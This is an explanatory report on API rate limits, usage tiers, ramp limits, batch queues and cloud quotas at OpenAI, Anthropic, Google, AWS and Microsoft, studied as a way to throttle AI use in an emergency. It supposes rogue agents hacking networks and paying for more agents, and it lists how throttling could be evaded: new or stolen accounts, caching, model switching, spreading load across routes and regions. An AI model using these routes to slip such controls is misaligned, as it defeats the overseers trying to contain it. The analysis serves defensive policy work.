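# Rate limits and usage tiers at commercial AI services as a basis for emergency throttling

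## What is a rate limit, and how could it serve as an emergency measure?

A rate limit is a cap on how much a customer may use an online service in a set period. Companies that sell access to AI models, including OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), set these limits for their customers, usually by the minute. The limits stop one customer from crowding out the rest and protect the servers from overload. Because companies set these limits, they could also lower them for emergency throttling, a temporary and deliberate cut in how much AI customers can use, short of a shutdown.

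These customers buy inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. A chatbot uses inference to produce each answer, and an AI agent uses it at every step of a task it works through on its own. Training, the long and costly process that creates the model, happens beforehand. Limits on customers therefore restrict only the inference that a company sells to outsiders, not its own training runs or its staff's use of its models.

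Models read and write text in tokens, and providers bill by the token. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that a token averages about three-quarters of a word in English. Some models also produce reasoning tokens, which providers bill as output even though they don't appear in the answer.

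### One request, from program to model and back

Suppose a law firm has a program that uses an AI model to summarize contracts. The program sends requests to the model through the provider's API, the interface that connects customers' software to the model. Each request contains the contract, an instruction and the name of the model, along with a secret key that identifies the firm.

A request must pass several checks before it reaches the model. If the message is too large, Cloudflare, a company that handles web traffic for Anthropic, rejects it before it reaches Anthropic's own servers, according to Anthropic's *Errors*. Otherwise the servers look up the key and find the organization it belongs to. They check that the key is valid and has the right permissions, that the account is funded, and that the organization has not used up its allowance. If a check fails, the servers refuse the request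 with a three-digit HTTP status code, like the familiar 404. OpenAI's *Error codes* contains a comparable list. Neither list gives the order of the checks, so the order here is simply the natural one.

| What goes wrong | OpenAI's code | Anthropic's code |
|---|---|---|
| The key is wrong or revoked | 401 | 401 |
| The key lacks the necessary permission | 401 | 403 |
| The request comes from an unsupported country | 403 | none listed |
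| Prepaid credit has run out, or billing has a problem | 429 | 402 |
| The customer has reached the provider's monthly ceiling | 429 | 429 |
| The customer has sent too many requests or tokens | 429 | 429 |
| The servers are overloaded | 503 | 529 |

The HTTP status code for throttling is 429, which Nottingham and Fielding (2012) defined in *Additional HTTP Status Codes* as the reply to a user who has sent too many requests in a given time. Each service decides how to identify its users and count their requests. The reply may include a Retry-After header, which gives the time to wait before another attempt.

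AI providers set at least two limits, one on requests per minute and one on tokens per minute, and a customer who reaches either has to stop. In an example from OpenAI's guide to rate limits, a customer limited to 20 requests and 150,000 tokens per minute has to stop after 20 tiny requests, with almost all the tokens unused. Tokens are harder to count than requests because nobody knows the length of an answer in advance. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes separate limits for input and output tokens. The servers estimate the input tokens at the start of a request and correct the estimate as they go, and they count output tokens as the model produces them. OpenAI instead counts either the maximum answer length set by the customer's program or an estimate based on the number of characters in the request, whichever is larger.

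If the firm's request passes, the servers split the contract into tokens, the model processes them and generates output tokens, and the servers return the summary as text. The response also includes a few lines showing how much of the firm's limit remains. In OpenAI's sample, 59 of 60 requests and 149,984 of 150,000 tokens remain.

When a request fails with a 429 error, the program usually retries automatically. Anthropic's official software libraries retry twice by default, with a growing delay, and follow the Retry-After header when the server sends one. OpenAI's libraries also retry, but OpenAI counts unsuccessful requests toward the per-minute limit, so resending a request continuously doesn't work. This behavior is useful in an emergency because much of the software that customers already run treats a 429 as a normal event and slows down. It also causes confusion, because a program can't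 distinguish an emergency cut from ordinary heavy traffic unless the provider gives the reason in the error message.

Engineers separate the data plane of a service, which does its main work, from the control plane, which creates and changes the settings that the data plane follows. *Control planes and data planes*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, traces the terms to network routers, where the data plane moves packets according to rules that the control plane makes and distributes. In the law firm example, the data plane refuses the 21st request, and the control plane sets the limit of 20. Providers already change such settings in the normal course of business, and emergency throttling would use the same settings for a different reason. Anthropic's *Rate Limits API* documentation, for example, tells customers to read their limits on a schedule instead of writing them into code, because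 the values change "when Anthropic adjusts them".

### The token bucket

Anthropic's API enforces its per-minute limits with the token bucket, an algorithm from network engineering that refills a customer's allowance continuously instead of resetting it at the end of each minute. The name is confusing here because the tokens were originally permits to send packets of data, not units of text. For a limit on tokens per minute, one permit covers one token of text.

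One way to set a rate limit is to give each customer a bucket that holds up to *B* permits. Permits arrive at a steady rate *r*, and any that arrive when the bucket is full are discarded. A request of size *S* passes if the bucket holds at least *S* permits, and the server then removes *S* of them. Otherwise, the request is non-compliant. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a university networking textbook, lists three ways to treat such traffic: delay it, drop it, or mark it for lower priority. A server that returns a 429 error drops the request and leaves the customer's software to wait and try again.

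From these rules follows a hard bound on use. Over any period of length *t*, a customer can spend only what was in the bucket at the start, which is at most *B*, plus what flowed in, which is at most *rt*. So

use in any period *t* ≤ *B* + *rt*.

The bound holds for any period, whenever it starts, and a customer can reach it only by starting with a full bucket and ending with an empty one. *Guaranteed Quality of Service* (Shenker et al., 1997) included the same formula in an internet standard for data traffic.

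Anthropic, for example, limits Claude Opus 5.5 to 2,000,000 input tokens per minute at the lowest of its standard tiers, not counting text that the model rereads from a cache. That is about 1.5 million English words, or fifteen longish novels. The refill rate *r* is 2,000,000 ÷ 60, or about 33,333 tokens per second. The capacity *B* is less certain. Anthropic describes an allowance that refills "up to your maximum limit", which suggests a bucket of 2,000,000 tokens. But it also warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests per minute as one request per second, which suggests a much smaller bucket.

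| Period | Most a customer can use if *B* = 2,000,000 | Most a customer can use if *B* = 33,333 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 4,000,000 | 2,033,333 |
| 10 minutes | 22,000,000 | 20,033,333 |
| 1 hour | 122,000,000 | 120,033,333 |
| 24 hours | 2,882,000,000 | 2,880,033,333 |

With the large bucket, a customer who has been idle can use twice the nominal limit in the first minute. Over a full day, that burst makes up less than 0.1% of the total, so the refill rate effectively determines how much the customer can use.

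The same arithmetic applies to an emergency cut. Suppose the provider lowers the limit tenfold, to 200,000 tokens per minute, while a customer's large bucket is full. If the provider slows the refill but leaves the bucket's contents alone, the customer can use 4,000,000 tokens in the next ten minutes, 2,000,000 from the bucket and 2,000,000 from the refill, compared with 22,000,000 before the cut. If the provider also shrinks the bucket to 200,000 tokens, the customer can use 2,200,000. Leaving the bucket full therefore nearly doubles the tokens available in the first ten minutes, but has almost no effect by the next day.

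The textbook treats another property of token buckets as a drawback. When one sender is idle, its unused share does not go to other senders, as it would under fair queuing. In an emergency, this property is desirable because tokens that a provider takes from one customer are not automatically added to another customer's allowance.

### What the limits are for

OpenAI says its rate limits protect against abuse, give everyone fair access, and help it manage the total load on its machines. Google gives the same three reasons for Gemini's limits. Anthropic does too, and adds that it wants to keep customers from spending more than they meant to.

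None of these lists includes emergency control. "Abuse" is the closest item, but OpenAI's example of it is someone flooding the API with requests to overload it or disrupt the service. That harms the provider's service, which is very different from a working model causing harm in the world. OpenAI's advice to companies that build products on its models is closer to emergency control. It suggests that they cap what each of their users can do, to guard against automated, high-volume misuse, and consider a hard stop or manual review for users who exceed the cap.

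A rate limit refuses requests in the same way whatever its purpose, but the purpose affects what a provider is likely to have prepared. A company that sets limits to share out capacity has reason to know which values keep its servers running well, but no particular reason to know which would contain a dangerous agent. The providers have at least left themselves room to lower their limits. Anthropic describes its limits as maximum allowed usage, "not guaranteed minimums", and Google also doesn't guarantee the limits it specifies.

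### Lowering limits in an emergency

Suppose AI agents running on a provider's models start breaking into company networks and using what they steal to pay for more agents. The provider can see usage climbing but cannot yet tell which accounts are responsible or whether the agents are following someone's instructions. It could switch the models off, but that would severely disrupt everyone who depends on them. It could also lower rate limits first and use the time to investigate. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) includes limits on access frequency among the restrictions a developer might impose on a model after release.

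Lowering a rate limit is milder than withdrawing a model, suspending an account or shutting down the service, because customers keep the model but get less of it per minute. Withdrawing a model leaves the provider's other models running, as happened in June 2026, when Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was disabling two models for all customers. Suspending an account cuts one customer off from the whole service without affecting the others. A shutdown stops the service for everyone. A limit of zero on one model for all customers amounts to a withdrawal, and a limit of zero on all models for one customer amounts to a suspension, but throttling also lets the provider set any limit between zero and the usual one.

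Those values are useful because they reduce the harm from a false alarm. Halving the limits would inconvenience heavy users for an afternoon, while withdrawing the provider's best model would break every product that relies on it. A provider can therefore justify throttling on weaker evidence than it would need for a withdrawal, so it can probably act earlier.

Limits also suit harm that compounds. Imagine agents under a single account that use 10,000 tokens a minute and double their use every ten minutes. With no ceiling, they would reach 2.6 billion tokens a minute after three hours. A limit of 2,000,000 tokens a minute stops the growth after about 76 minutes, and a limit of 200,000 stops it after about 43. But this works only while the agents stay under that account. By the textbook's rule for combining senders, *N* customers with the same limit can together use up to *N*(*B* + *rt*),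 so agents that can open or steal new accounts can keep increasing their use.

A more basic objection is that some harm needs very few tokens. At the tier in the example above, a customer may draw 400,000 output tokens a minute from Claude Opus 5.5. A 90 percent cut would leave 40,000, or around 30,000 words a minute if none are used for hidden reasoning. Instructions for making a weapon would fit into a small fraction of that. Because a rate limit ignores the content of requests, it most affects customers with large legitimate workloads, such as hospitals and banks, and may not affect a careful criminal with a small one. Throttling can address harm that scales with volume, but a provider needs filters, suspensions or a withdrawal to address harm that doesn't.

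Even where volume is the problem, emergency throttling depends on speed, reach, authority and coordination. Speed is the time from a decision to the first refusals. If a cut takes an hour to reach the servers, use that doubles every ten minutes will have grown 64-fold by then. Reach is the share of AI activity that a lower limit would stop. A customer whose normal use is below the new limit would be unaffected. Authority concerns who in the company or government may order a cut, and what the provider has promised its customers. Coordination matters because a customer that gets a 429 from one provider can send the same work to another that hasn't lowered its limits.

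## How do OpenAI, Anthropic and Google limit customers of their own APIs?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google limit customers of their own APIs in broadly the same way. Each customer has a usage tier, a rank based mainly on spending and account history. The tier determines how fast the customer may use each model and how much it may spend in a month. But the companies count different things, so a 90 percent cut would mean something different at each.

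### Anthropic

Anthropic has five tiers. It may start new organizations in the Evaluation tier, partly to prevent fraud. Limits in that tier are lower than the published ones and rise automatically as the account builds a history. The Start, Build and Scale tiers have published limits. The Custom tier is for accounts whose limits an account team manages, according to Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API*. The table shows the limits Anthropic published in late 2026 for two of its models.

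| Tier | Monthly spend cap | Claude Fable 5.2, input / output tokens per minute | Claude Opus 5.5, input / output tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 500,000 / 100,000 | 2,000,000 / 400,000 |
| Build | $1,000 | 1,500,000 / 300,000 | 5,000,000 / 1,000,000 |
| Scale | $200,000 | 4,000,000 / 800,000 | 10,000,000 / 2,000,000 |
| Custom | none | by arrangement | by arrangement |

A customer that reaches its spend cap gets 429 errors until midnight UTC on the first day of the next month, unless it moves to a higher tier. The response has no Retry-After header, but it contains a code, "enforced_spend_limit_reached", so that software can tell this case from an ordinary rate limit. A provider throttling customers in an emergency could use the same field to give the reason.

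Anthropic's rate limits apply to an organization as a whole, with a separate limit for each model or group of models. Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 share one limit, Fable 5 and 5.1 share another, and the three Mythos models share a third. The Start tier has ten separate limits on input tokens, which add up to 17 million tokens a minute. Opus 5.5 accounts for 2 million of that. If Anthropic cut the Opus 5.5 limit by 90 percent and left the others unchanged, a Start customer willing to switch models could still use 15.2 million input tokens a minute.

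Customers can divide their allowance among workspaces, which are separate areas within an organization's account. In Anthropic's example, an organization with a limit of 40,000 input tokens per minute restricts one workspace to 30,000, which leaves at least 10,000 for the others. A company that suspects one of its projects could lower the limit on that project's workspace without waiting for Anthropic.

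The published input limits understate how much text a customer can process, because of prompt caching. An agent working through a long task sends the model the same instructions and the same growing history at every step. With caching, the servers save their work on that repeated beginning and reuse it. Anthropic doesn't count tokens that the model reads from the cache. If *L* is the limit and *h* is the share of input that comes from the cache, then

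total input per minute = *L* / (1 − *h*).

A customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute can process 10 million if 80 percent of them are cached, because only the 2 million new tokens count toward the limit. If 90 percent are cached, it can process 20 million. That share is realistic for agents, since OpenAI describes an agent deployment on its own models in which more than 90 percent of input tokens came from the cache.

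Customers can get around a lower input limit by caching more of their input, because cached tokens don't count toward it. A customer that raised its cached share from 80 to 90 percent would halve its uncached share, offsetting a halving of the limit. The output limit has no such exemption, since the model has to generate every output token. Anyone trying to slow down agents on Claude should therefore cut the output limit too, and probably by a larger percentage.

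Anthropic sets separate limits for batch requests and hosted agents. Customers who can wait for their answers can send requests in batches, and an organization may have up to 200,000 of these requests waiting at Start, 300,000 at Build and 500,000 at Scale, across all models. The limit counts requests regardless of their length. Anthropic also hosts agents for customers through Claude Managed Agents, where each organization may send up to 300 requests a minute to create agents, sessions and the like. Lowering that limit would slow the launch of new agents on the service without changing the per-minute token limits, but it would not affect agents hosted elsewhere.

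### OpenAI

OpenAI cut its usage tiers from five to three on October 6, 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026). An organization moves up a tier automatically when its total purchases of prepaid credit reach a threshold. There is also a free tier, with a usage limit of $100 a month. The table combines the tiers OpenAI listed in November 2026 with the batch limits from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's reference page for its most capable model line. Sol and Terra have the same per-minute limits as Astra. Luna is a much cheaper model.

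| Tier | Credit purchases needed | Monthly usage limit | Astra, tokens per minute | Luna, tokens per minute | Astra, tokens in batch queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | $5 | $500 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Launch | $100 | $5,000 | 4,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 200,000,000 |
| Grow | $500 | $200,000 | 40,000,000 | 180,000,000 | 15,000,000,000 |

The top tier costs little to enter but is expensive to use at its full rate. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens, so a Grow customer sending new input at the full 40 million tokens a minute would spend $400 a minute and reach the monthly limit of $200,000 in 8 hours and 20 minutes. A Build customer sending input at its full rate would reach $500 in 50 minutes. These figures ignore output, which costs five times as much as new input, and cached input, which costs a tenth as much.

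The rate limit restricts a customer over minutes and hours, and the usage limit over the month. A customer that spread its $200,000 monthly allowance evenly over 30 days could buy about 463,000 tokens a minute, little more than 1 percent of the Grow rate limit. If OpenAI cut that rate limit by 90 percent, the customer could still spend the whole allowance in three and a half days. A cut that has to last for weeks would therefore need to lower the monthly limit as well.

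OpenAI applies its limits to organizations and to the projects within them, not to individual users. If a company's app serves a million people, lowering the company's limit slows all of them. OpenAI can block requests more selectively, because customers can attach an identifier for each end user to their requests. A dashboard released in June 2026 shows which identifiers had requests blocked for safety reasons.

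Cached input counts in full toward OpenAI's limits but not toward Anthropic's, so the two companies' numbers are hard to compare. Anthropic allows 10 million input tokens on Opus 5.5 at Scale, a quarter of Grow's 40 million. But if three quarters of the input comes from the cache, Anthropic's limit also allows 40 million, and with a higher share it allows more.

OpenAI may count the maximum answer length that a program sets instead of the length of the actual answer, so setting the maximum too high can waste most of an allowance. Astra can produce up to 128,000 tokens in one answer. A Build customer whose program always asks for that maximum can make only seven requests a minute, even if every answer is one word long, and couldn't make any after a tenfold cut. A program that did the same work with a lower maximum might not be affected by the cut. Anthropic's limits don't depend on this setting.

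OpenAI puts work that can wait into a separate queue and caps the total input tokens queued for a model. Tokens count toward the cap from when the customer submits the job until it finishes. According to OpenAI's December 2026 guide, the cap covers both batch jobs and background requests for which the customer accepts a wait of up to two or eight hours. Background requests that should finish as soon as possible are subject to the ordinary limits.

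At the Grow tier, the queue for Astra can hold 15 billion tokens, more than a customer could send in six hours at its full per-minute limit. Lowering the per-minute limit doesn't affect queued tokens. Lowering the queue limit might only stop new jobs from joining, since OpenAI checks the token count when a job is submitted. To throttle a large customer properly, OpenAI would also have to process the queue more slowly.

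Since July 22, 2026, OpenAI customers have been able to set a hard spend limit for an organization or a project, and the API returns a 429 error when spending reaches it. OpenAI's *Spend limits* warns that a little extra usage can get through before the limit takes effect. OpenAI's *Rate limits and spend with Terraform* explains how to set request and token limits for one model in one project with Terraform, a common tool for managing online services through configuration files. A large company could write an emergency configuration in advance and apply it to all its projects.

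### Google

Google's limits for the Gemini API depend more on spending. On March 16, Stephen and Babar (2026) announced in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* that every tier would have a maximum monthly spend across a customer's whole billing account. Google also lowered the spending needed to reach the higher tiers and made upgrades automatic. Limits on spending over ten minutes appeared in Google's documentation on June 23, according to Tech Dev Notes' log of changes, *Gemini API documentation updates* (2026).

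| Tier | Qualification | Spending limit per 10 minutes | Monthly spend cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | an active project | none | none |
| Tier 1 | an active billing account | $10 | $250 |
| Tier 2 | $100 paid, 3 days since first payment | $200 | $2,000 |
| Tier 3 | $1,000 paid, 30 days since first payment | $200 | $20,000 to $100,000 or more |

These figures come from one version of Google's guide. In another version, the Tier 2 limit is $50 per ten minutes. The ten-minute limits don't apply to every account, since Google also considers billing history and account standing. Payments for any Google Cloud service count toward the higher tiers, so a company that has rented Google's servers for years can start using Gemini in the top tier.

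The ten-minute limit works on a rolling window, so at any moment Google counts the spending of the previous ten minutes. A Tier 1 customer spending the full $10 in each window would reach its monthly cap in just over four hours. A Tier 3 customer with a $20,000 cap would take about 17 hours.

For emergency throttling, a dollar limit has an advantage over a token limit because it covers input and output with a single number and gives more weight to expensive models, which are usually more capable. A customer can't avoid it just by moving from one expensive model to another. However, price cuts loosen the limit. When OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent on July 30, 2026, any dollar limit on that model began to allow five times as many tokens.

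Google also has ordinary rate limits on requests per minute, input tokens per minute and requests per day. It doesn't publish the per-minute figures, and customers have to look up their own in AI Studio, Google's website for developers. The limits apply to each project, not each key, so a customer can't get more capacity by creating more keys, but might by creating more projects. According to Google's *Billing*, every project linked to a billing account inherits that account's tier and limits, which suggests that a customer with ten projects has ten sets of per-minute limits. The monthly cap removes most of that advantage, because Google adds up the spending of all linked projects and pauses all of them when the total reaches the cap.

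Many Google accounts run on prepaid credit. When the balance reaches zero, every key in every linked project stops working at once. Google can therefore already cut off an entire customer automatically, though it does so for non-payment.

Google limits how many tokens a customer can have queued in batch jobs for each model. In a list from before the release of Gemini 4, the limit for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is 5 million tokens at Tier 1, 500 million at Tier 2 and 1 billion at Tier 3. A customer can have up to 100 batch jobs in progress at a time. These limits are separate from those on ordinary requests, as they are at OpenAI, so a provider that forgot to lower them in an emergency would leave a large amount of usage unrestricted.

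### Limits on growth

Anthropic and OpenAI also have ramp limits, which restrict how quickly a customer's use may grow. A customer can be far below its rate limit and still get a 429 error because its traffic rose too suddenly. These limits are meant to protect the servers from surges, but they also restrain harm that compounds.

OpenAI gives a rule of thumb: once a customer's traffic reaches 1 million input tokens per minute, it should grow by no more than 50 percent every 15 minutes. The exact threshold varies with the model and the traffic. For a Grow customer on Astra that follows the rule, growth looks like this:

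| Minutes after reaching 1 million | Tokens per minute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 30 | 2,250,000 |
| 60 | 5,060,000 |
| 90 | 11,390,000 |
| 120 | 25,630,000 |
| 135 | 38,440,000 |
| 150 | 40,000,000 (the rate limit) |

After *n* increases, the customer is at 1.5ⁿ million tokens per minute. Reaching 40 million takes ln 40 / ln 1.5 ≈ 9.1 increases, which is about 2 hours and 17 minutes if growth is smooth, or two and a half hours in 15-minute steps. The agents imagined in the previous section, which double their use every ten minutes, would need 53 minutes without a ramp limit, so the rule gives OpenAI about 84 extra minutes to notice them. The rule does not apply below 1 million tokens per minute, where those agents would spend their first hour.

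Anthropic's ramp limit works differently. For each model, the servers take the customer's highest use per minute in the recent past, *P*, and add a fixed step, *s*. The result can't fall below a starting amount, *a*, or rise above the rate limit, *L*. In symbols,

ramp limit = min(*L*, max(*a*, *P* + *s*)).

Anthropic doesn't publish *s* or *a*, which vary by model, but the error message usually includes the step and the current limit. If the step is 100,000 tokens, a customer can grow from 1 million to 10 million tokens a minute in 90 minutes, close to the 85 minutes needed under OpenAI's rule. Growing from 10 million to 40 million, for a customer with such a high limit, would take another five hours at Anthropic but only 51 minutes at OpenAI. A fixed step limits customers to linear growth, which restrains them more as they get bigger, while a percentage limit still allows exponential growth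 at a slower rate.

Neither company's ramp limit would stop a careful attacker. Both companies measure growth by organization, so someone with many accounts can increase usage slowly on each. Anthropic also exempts batches from ramp limits and doesn't count cached input. Stolen accounts are a worse problem. If a company regularly peaks at 8 million tokens a minute during the day, an attacker with its key can use 8 million a minute at night without exceeding the ramp limit, provided that "the recent past", which Anthropic doesn't define, includes the afternoon.

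Still, Anthropic could use the ramp limit in an emergency by setting the step to zero, which would be gentler than lowering anyone's rate limit. Customers above the starting amount could keep working at up to their recent peak but could not exceed it. A hospital with a steady workload would hardly notice, while a swarm of agents that had been doubling would stop at its current size. This would be a good first response to a vague alarm.

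Such a freeze couldn't last very long, though. The limit follows recent use, so it would fall whenever a customer's use fell, and with no step it couldn't rise again. If the limit were based on only the last few hours, a company that made few requests overnight would be stuck near the starting amount in the morning. For a longer freeze, Anthropic would have to hold each customer's peak at its value when the freeze began, or use a small step instead of none.

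Ramp limits would also help at the end of an emergency. When a provider restores normal limits, every customer with a backlog will want to clear it immediately. After a long cut, customers' recent peaks will be low, so ramp limits would spread their return over an hour or two instead of letting them all return in the same minute.

### The three systems compared

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
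| Unit | requests, input tokens not read from the cache, and output tokens, per minute | requests and estimated tokens per minute, including cached input | requests and input tokens per minute, requests per day, dollars per ten minutes |
| Scope | organization, with optional workspace limits | organization and project | project, with a monthly cap on the billing account |
| Basis of tier | usage history and account standing | total credit purchases | total payments to Google Cloud and time since the first payment |
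| Batch queue | requests, all models together | input tokens, per model | tokens, per model |
| Limit on growth | recent peak plus a fixed step | about 50 percent per 15 minutes above 1 million tokens | none in its guide to limits |
| Published | per-minute limits and spend caps for Start, Build and Scale | per-minute and monthly limits for each tier | spending and batch limits, but not per-minute limits |

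How customers qualify for a tier matters most when someone opens new accounts to get around a cut in their limits. OpenAI lists no waiting period, so $500 in credit purchases is enough for its highest limits. Google makes customers wait 30 days for Tier 3, and Anthropic can hold newcomers in Evaluation. A waiting period is an obstacle to agents that pay with stolen money, because they may have plenty of money but little time. In an emergency, a provider could stop all automatic upgrades, which would barely affect existing customers.

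Limits have also risen a great deal in little more than a year. Willison's September 2025 blog post, *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*, listed the highest standard limits at the time. Anthropic's top tier allowed 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens per minute, which are now the Start tier's limits for Opus 5.5. OpenAI had just raised the limit for its lowest paid tier on GPT-5 from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens per minute, and the equivalent limit for Astra is now 1 million. OpenAI's top limit is still 40 million, but a customer now reaches it after $500 in purchases instead of $1,000.

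An 80 percent cut at Anthropic's Scale tier would only return Opus 5.5 customers to the top limit of September 2025. The cut would still hurt companies that have built products that depend on the higher limits, but people ran serious businesses on Claude at the old ones.

### Cutting everyone, one tier, one model or one customer

A provider that wants to slow all its customers down has no single published number to change. For the Messages API, the main interface to Claude, Anthropic publishes 90 separate per-minute limits: three measures for each of ten models or groups of models, at three tiers. It also has separate limits for batches, hosted agents and a faster mode that costs extra. The sensible way to cut all of these would be one multiplier that the servers apply to every limit, such as 0.5 to halve them. None of the three companies describes such a multiplier in its guide to limits.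 Without one, staff would have to prepare a complete set of lower values beforehand.

Lowering the limits for one tier is simpler, because a tier is already a list of limits. A provider could start with the entry tiers, where new accounts are, and spare established businesses. This would suit an emergency involving fraudulent accounts, but would be the wrong choice if attackers were using keys stolen from large companies, which have the highest limits.

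To slow one model, a provider would lower that model's limits at every tier, which makes sense if only the newest model has a dangerous ability. This is harder when models share a limit. Anthropic couldn't slow Opus 4.8 alone without first giving it its own limit. OpenAI also has groups of models with shared limits, which are listed on customers' account pages.

All three companies set limits for individual customers, mostly because customers ask for more. Anthropic negotiates Custom limits, and Google reviews requests for increases one by one. OpenAI tells customers to look up their own usage limit and not to assume that every account has the same one. A system that can raise one organization's limit can presumably also lower it.

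The largest customers contribute most to total usage, but they are the hardest to throttle with these systems. Anthropic's custom accounts and Google customers who pay by invoice have no monthly spend cap. Their per-minute limits are set by individual agreements, so a provider would have to change them separately. Some large customers also buy capacity that OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* describes as additional to rate limits, so cutting the rate limits alone might not reduce it.

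## How do cloud platforms limit the same models, and what capacity is sold in advance?

Anthropic sells Claude directly, but customers can also buy it from three cloud platforms. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells it through Amazon Bedrock, Google through Google Cloud, and Microsoft through Microsoft Foundry, part of its Azure cloud. Each platform has its own accounts, bills and limits, which it calls quotas. Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models in Foundry. According to OpenAI, customers can use its models in Bedrock too, and AWS bills them for it. If a developer lowered only the limits on its own API, customers of the cloud platforms could keep using its models as before.

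### Who runs the servers and who sets the limits

A customer can get Claude Opus 4.8, for example, in at least seven ways.

| Where the customer buys it | Who runs the model | On whose infrastructure | Who handles the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Anthropic | Anthropic's | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Amazon's | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Amazon's | AWS |
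| Google Cloud, "Anthropic managed" | Anthropic | Google's | probably Anthropic |
| Google Cloud, "Google managed" | Google | Google's | Google |
| Foundry, "hosted on Azure" | Anthropic | Microsoft's | Microsoft |
| Foundry, "hosted on Anthropic" | Anthropic | Anthropic's | Microsoft |

AWS runs the model in Amazon Bedrock and manages the quotas. Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS, which customers reach with an AWS login and pay for on their AWS bill. Anthropic manages that service's limits without using AWS's quota system, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* and AWS's *Rate limits and quotas*.

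Google Cloud, like AWS, offers Claude in two versions. Google operates one and sets its quotas, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. The other gives customers Anthropic's full platform, with the model running on Google Cloud and Google sending the invoice, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*. Anthropic presumably sets the limits for that version, as it does in the equivalent arrangement with AWS.

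According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, customers can choose Azure's infrastructure or Anthropic's, and Anthropic operates the service in both cases. But customers request higher limits from Microsoft, and responses lack the headers that normally show how much of an Anthropic limit remains. In an emergency, Microsoft could probably slow Claude in Foundry by lowering quotas, and Anthropic could probably do so by refusing requests at its servers.

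Anthropic has the least control over Bedrock and the Google-managed version. It would have to ask AWS and Google to lower their quotas, and it might not know which customers to slow. Bedrock customers don't need an Anthropic account, and AWS processes their data, so Anthropic probably can't identify a customer whose agents are misbehaving. It knows more about Foundry customers because it stores their identifiers, usage data and safety classifier scores on its own systems, even when the model runs on Azure.

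AWS also has some control over Claude Platform on AWS, because its systems check each customer's login before forwarding a request to Anthropic. AWS could presumably block a customer at that step, but it has no quota to lower. Customers can use the same login system to restrict their own software. Anthropic publishes a sample policy that blocks batch jobs but allows real-time requests, which a company could keep ready for an emergency. Agents that Anthropic hosts through this service can run for only six hours without user input before the customer has to reauthenticate them, a limit that doesn't apply on Anthropic's direct service.

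Cutting one allowance has less effect when a customer has several separate allowances for the same model. Claude Platform on AWS draws on a different pool of capacity from the Claude API and Bedrock, and Anthropic tells customers that they can "fail over between them", which means switching when one service is unavailable. A customer at the Start tier on both the Claude API and Claude Platform on AWS has a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute for Opus 5.5 on each. If Anthropic cuts only the Claude API limit by 90 percent, the customer still has 2.2 million of its original 4 million, a total cut of 45 percent. With *k* equal allowances, a cut of fraction *c* to one of them reduces the total by only *c*/*k*. A customer who spread work evenly over all seven routes would lose 13 percent from the same 90 percent cut to one route.

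### Amazon Bedrock

Bedrock has a separate quota for each model in each region (a group of data centers in one area, such as Ohio or Tokyo). It also has two endpoints, the web addresses where customers send requests, and each has its own quotas. A customer that uses up its quota for a model at one endpoint can send more requests for the same model to the other.

At the main endpoint, one quota of tokens per minute covers input and output together, according to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint*. AWS converts output tokens into quota at a burndown rate, which depends on the model. If the rate is *b*, then

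quota used = input tokens + *b* × output tokens.

If *b* is 5, a request with 10,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens uses 20,000 tokens of quota, half of it for the output. A quota of 1 million tokens a minute allows 50 such requests a minute, or five after a 90 percent cut. AWS could restrict both input and output by lowering this one quota, whereas Anthropic would have to lower two limits on its own API. Some models also have a quota on requests per minute, but Opus 4.7 and 4.8 do not.

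The main endpoint also has a daily quota for each model. By default it equals the per-minute quota times the 1,440 minutes in a day, so it restricts customers further only if AWS sets it lower. AWS warns that new accounts may receive reduced quotas.

Lowering the daily quota alone would be a poor response to a fast-moving emergency. After a 90 percent cut, a customer could still use its full per-minute quota for 2.4 hours before losing access for the rest of the day, and one that averaged 5 percent of its per-minute quota would be unaffected. A daily quota, like OpenAI's monthly limit, is better suited to a longer cut.

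Bedrock's second endpoint accepts requests in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own formats. It has separate quotas for input and output, and input that the model reads from a cache doesn't count. AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint* describes how the servers check each request:

1. They add the input tokens to the maximum answer length set by the customer's program. If the sum exceeds what remains of the input quota, they return a 429 error.
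2. They count output tokens as the model produces them. If the output quota runs out partway, the model stops and the customer gets an unfinished answer, marked with the reason.
3. They give back the part of the reservation that the answer didn't use. A request with 20,000 input tokens and a maximum answer of 8,000 reserves 28,000. If the answer has 1,000 tokens, the customer gets 7,000 back.

The second step is unusual because it interrupts work already under way, whereas most rate limits only refuse new requests. That would help against an agent in the middle of a very long answer, but a poorly written program could ignore the marker and treat an incomplete document as finished.

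AWS warns that this endpoint may apply additional internal rate limits that don't appear among a customer's quotas. AWS doesn't explain how these limits work, but the warning suggests that the company can slow customers down without editing their quotas one by one.

AWS would have to edit many quotas to throttle a model in an emergency. It offered the second endpoint in 13 regions when it made these quotas visible to customers, according to *Amazon Bedrock expands support for Service Quotas* (2026). A model available in all 13 would have 26 quotas per customer account at that endpoint alone. Customers who don't mind where their data goes can use several regions at once, so cutting quotas in Virginia would achieve little if those in Ohio and Oregon stayed the same.

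### Microsoft Foundry

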